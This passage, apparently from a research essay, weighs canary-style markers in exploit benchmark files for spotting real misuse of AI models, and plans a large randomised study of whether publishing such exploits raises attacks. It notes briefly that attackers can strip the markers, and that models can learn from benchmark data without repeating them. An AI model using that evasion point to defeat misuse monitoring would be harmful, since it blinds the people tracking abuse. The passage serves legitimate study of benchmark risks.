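Companies that investigate attackers would have to know the markers. AI providers could then search for them in the accounts they ban, and a group like Talos could search the files it recovers. A team could arrange this with few resources, even without a randomised study. Cases of misuse would be more likely to be recognised, so a lack of reports would be stronger evidence against misuse than it is now.

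Markers would still leave a lot of misuse undetected. An attacker can delete them, and a model that rewrites a script may remove them by accident. They are also an unreliable way to detect training on the benchmark, because although a model sometimes repeats distinctive text from its training data, it can learn from a trajectory without reproducing the marker. If an open-weight model did reproduce one, this would show that its developer had trained on the benchmark, but not that anyone had misused the model.

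#### Sample size and ethics

Attacks on any particular flaw are rare, so the study would have to be large. Suppose attackers normally exploit 1.4% of flaws within a month, as in Mosk's data, and publication doubles this to 2.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,650 flaws in each of two groups, or 3,300 in total, which is nearly four times as many as in ExploitGym. The real number would probably be higher, because attackers are less interested in old flaws than in the newly disclosed ones Mosk counted. Several benchmark teams would have to combine their tasks, or the researchers would have to count something more common than successful exploitation, such as attempts against decoy servers.

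The study would also be limited by what researchers can ethically publish. They couldn't randomise the release of exploits for flaws that many people had not yet patched, only of material they would have been willing to publish anyway, such as tasks based on old flaws with widely installed patches. The results would therefore be most reliable for the files least likely to cause harm.
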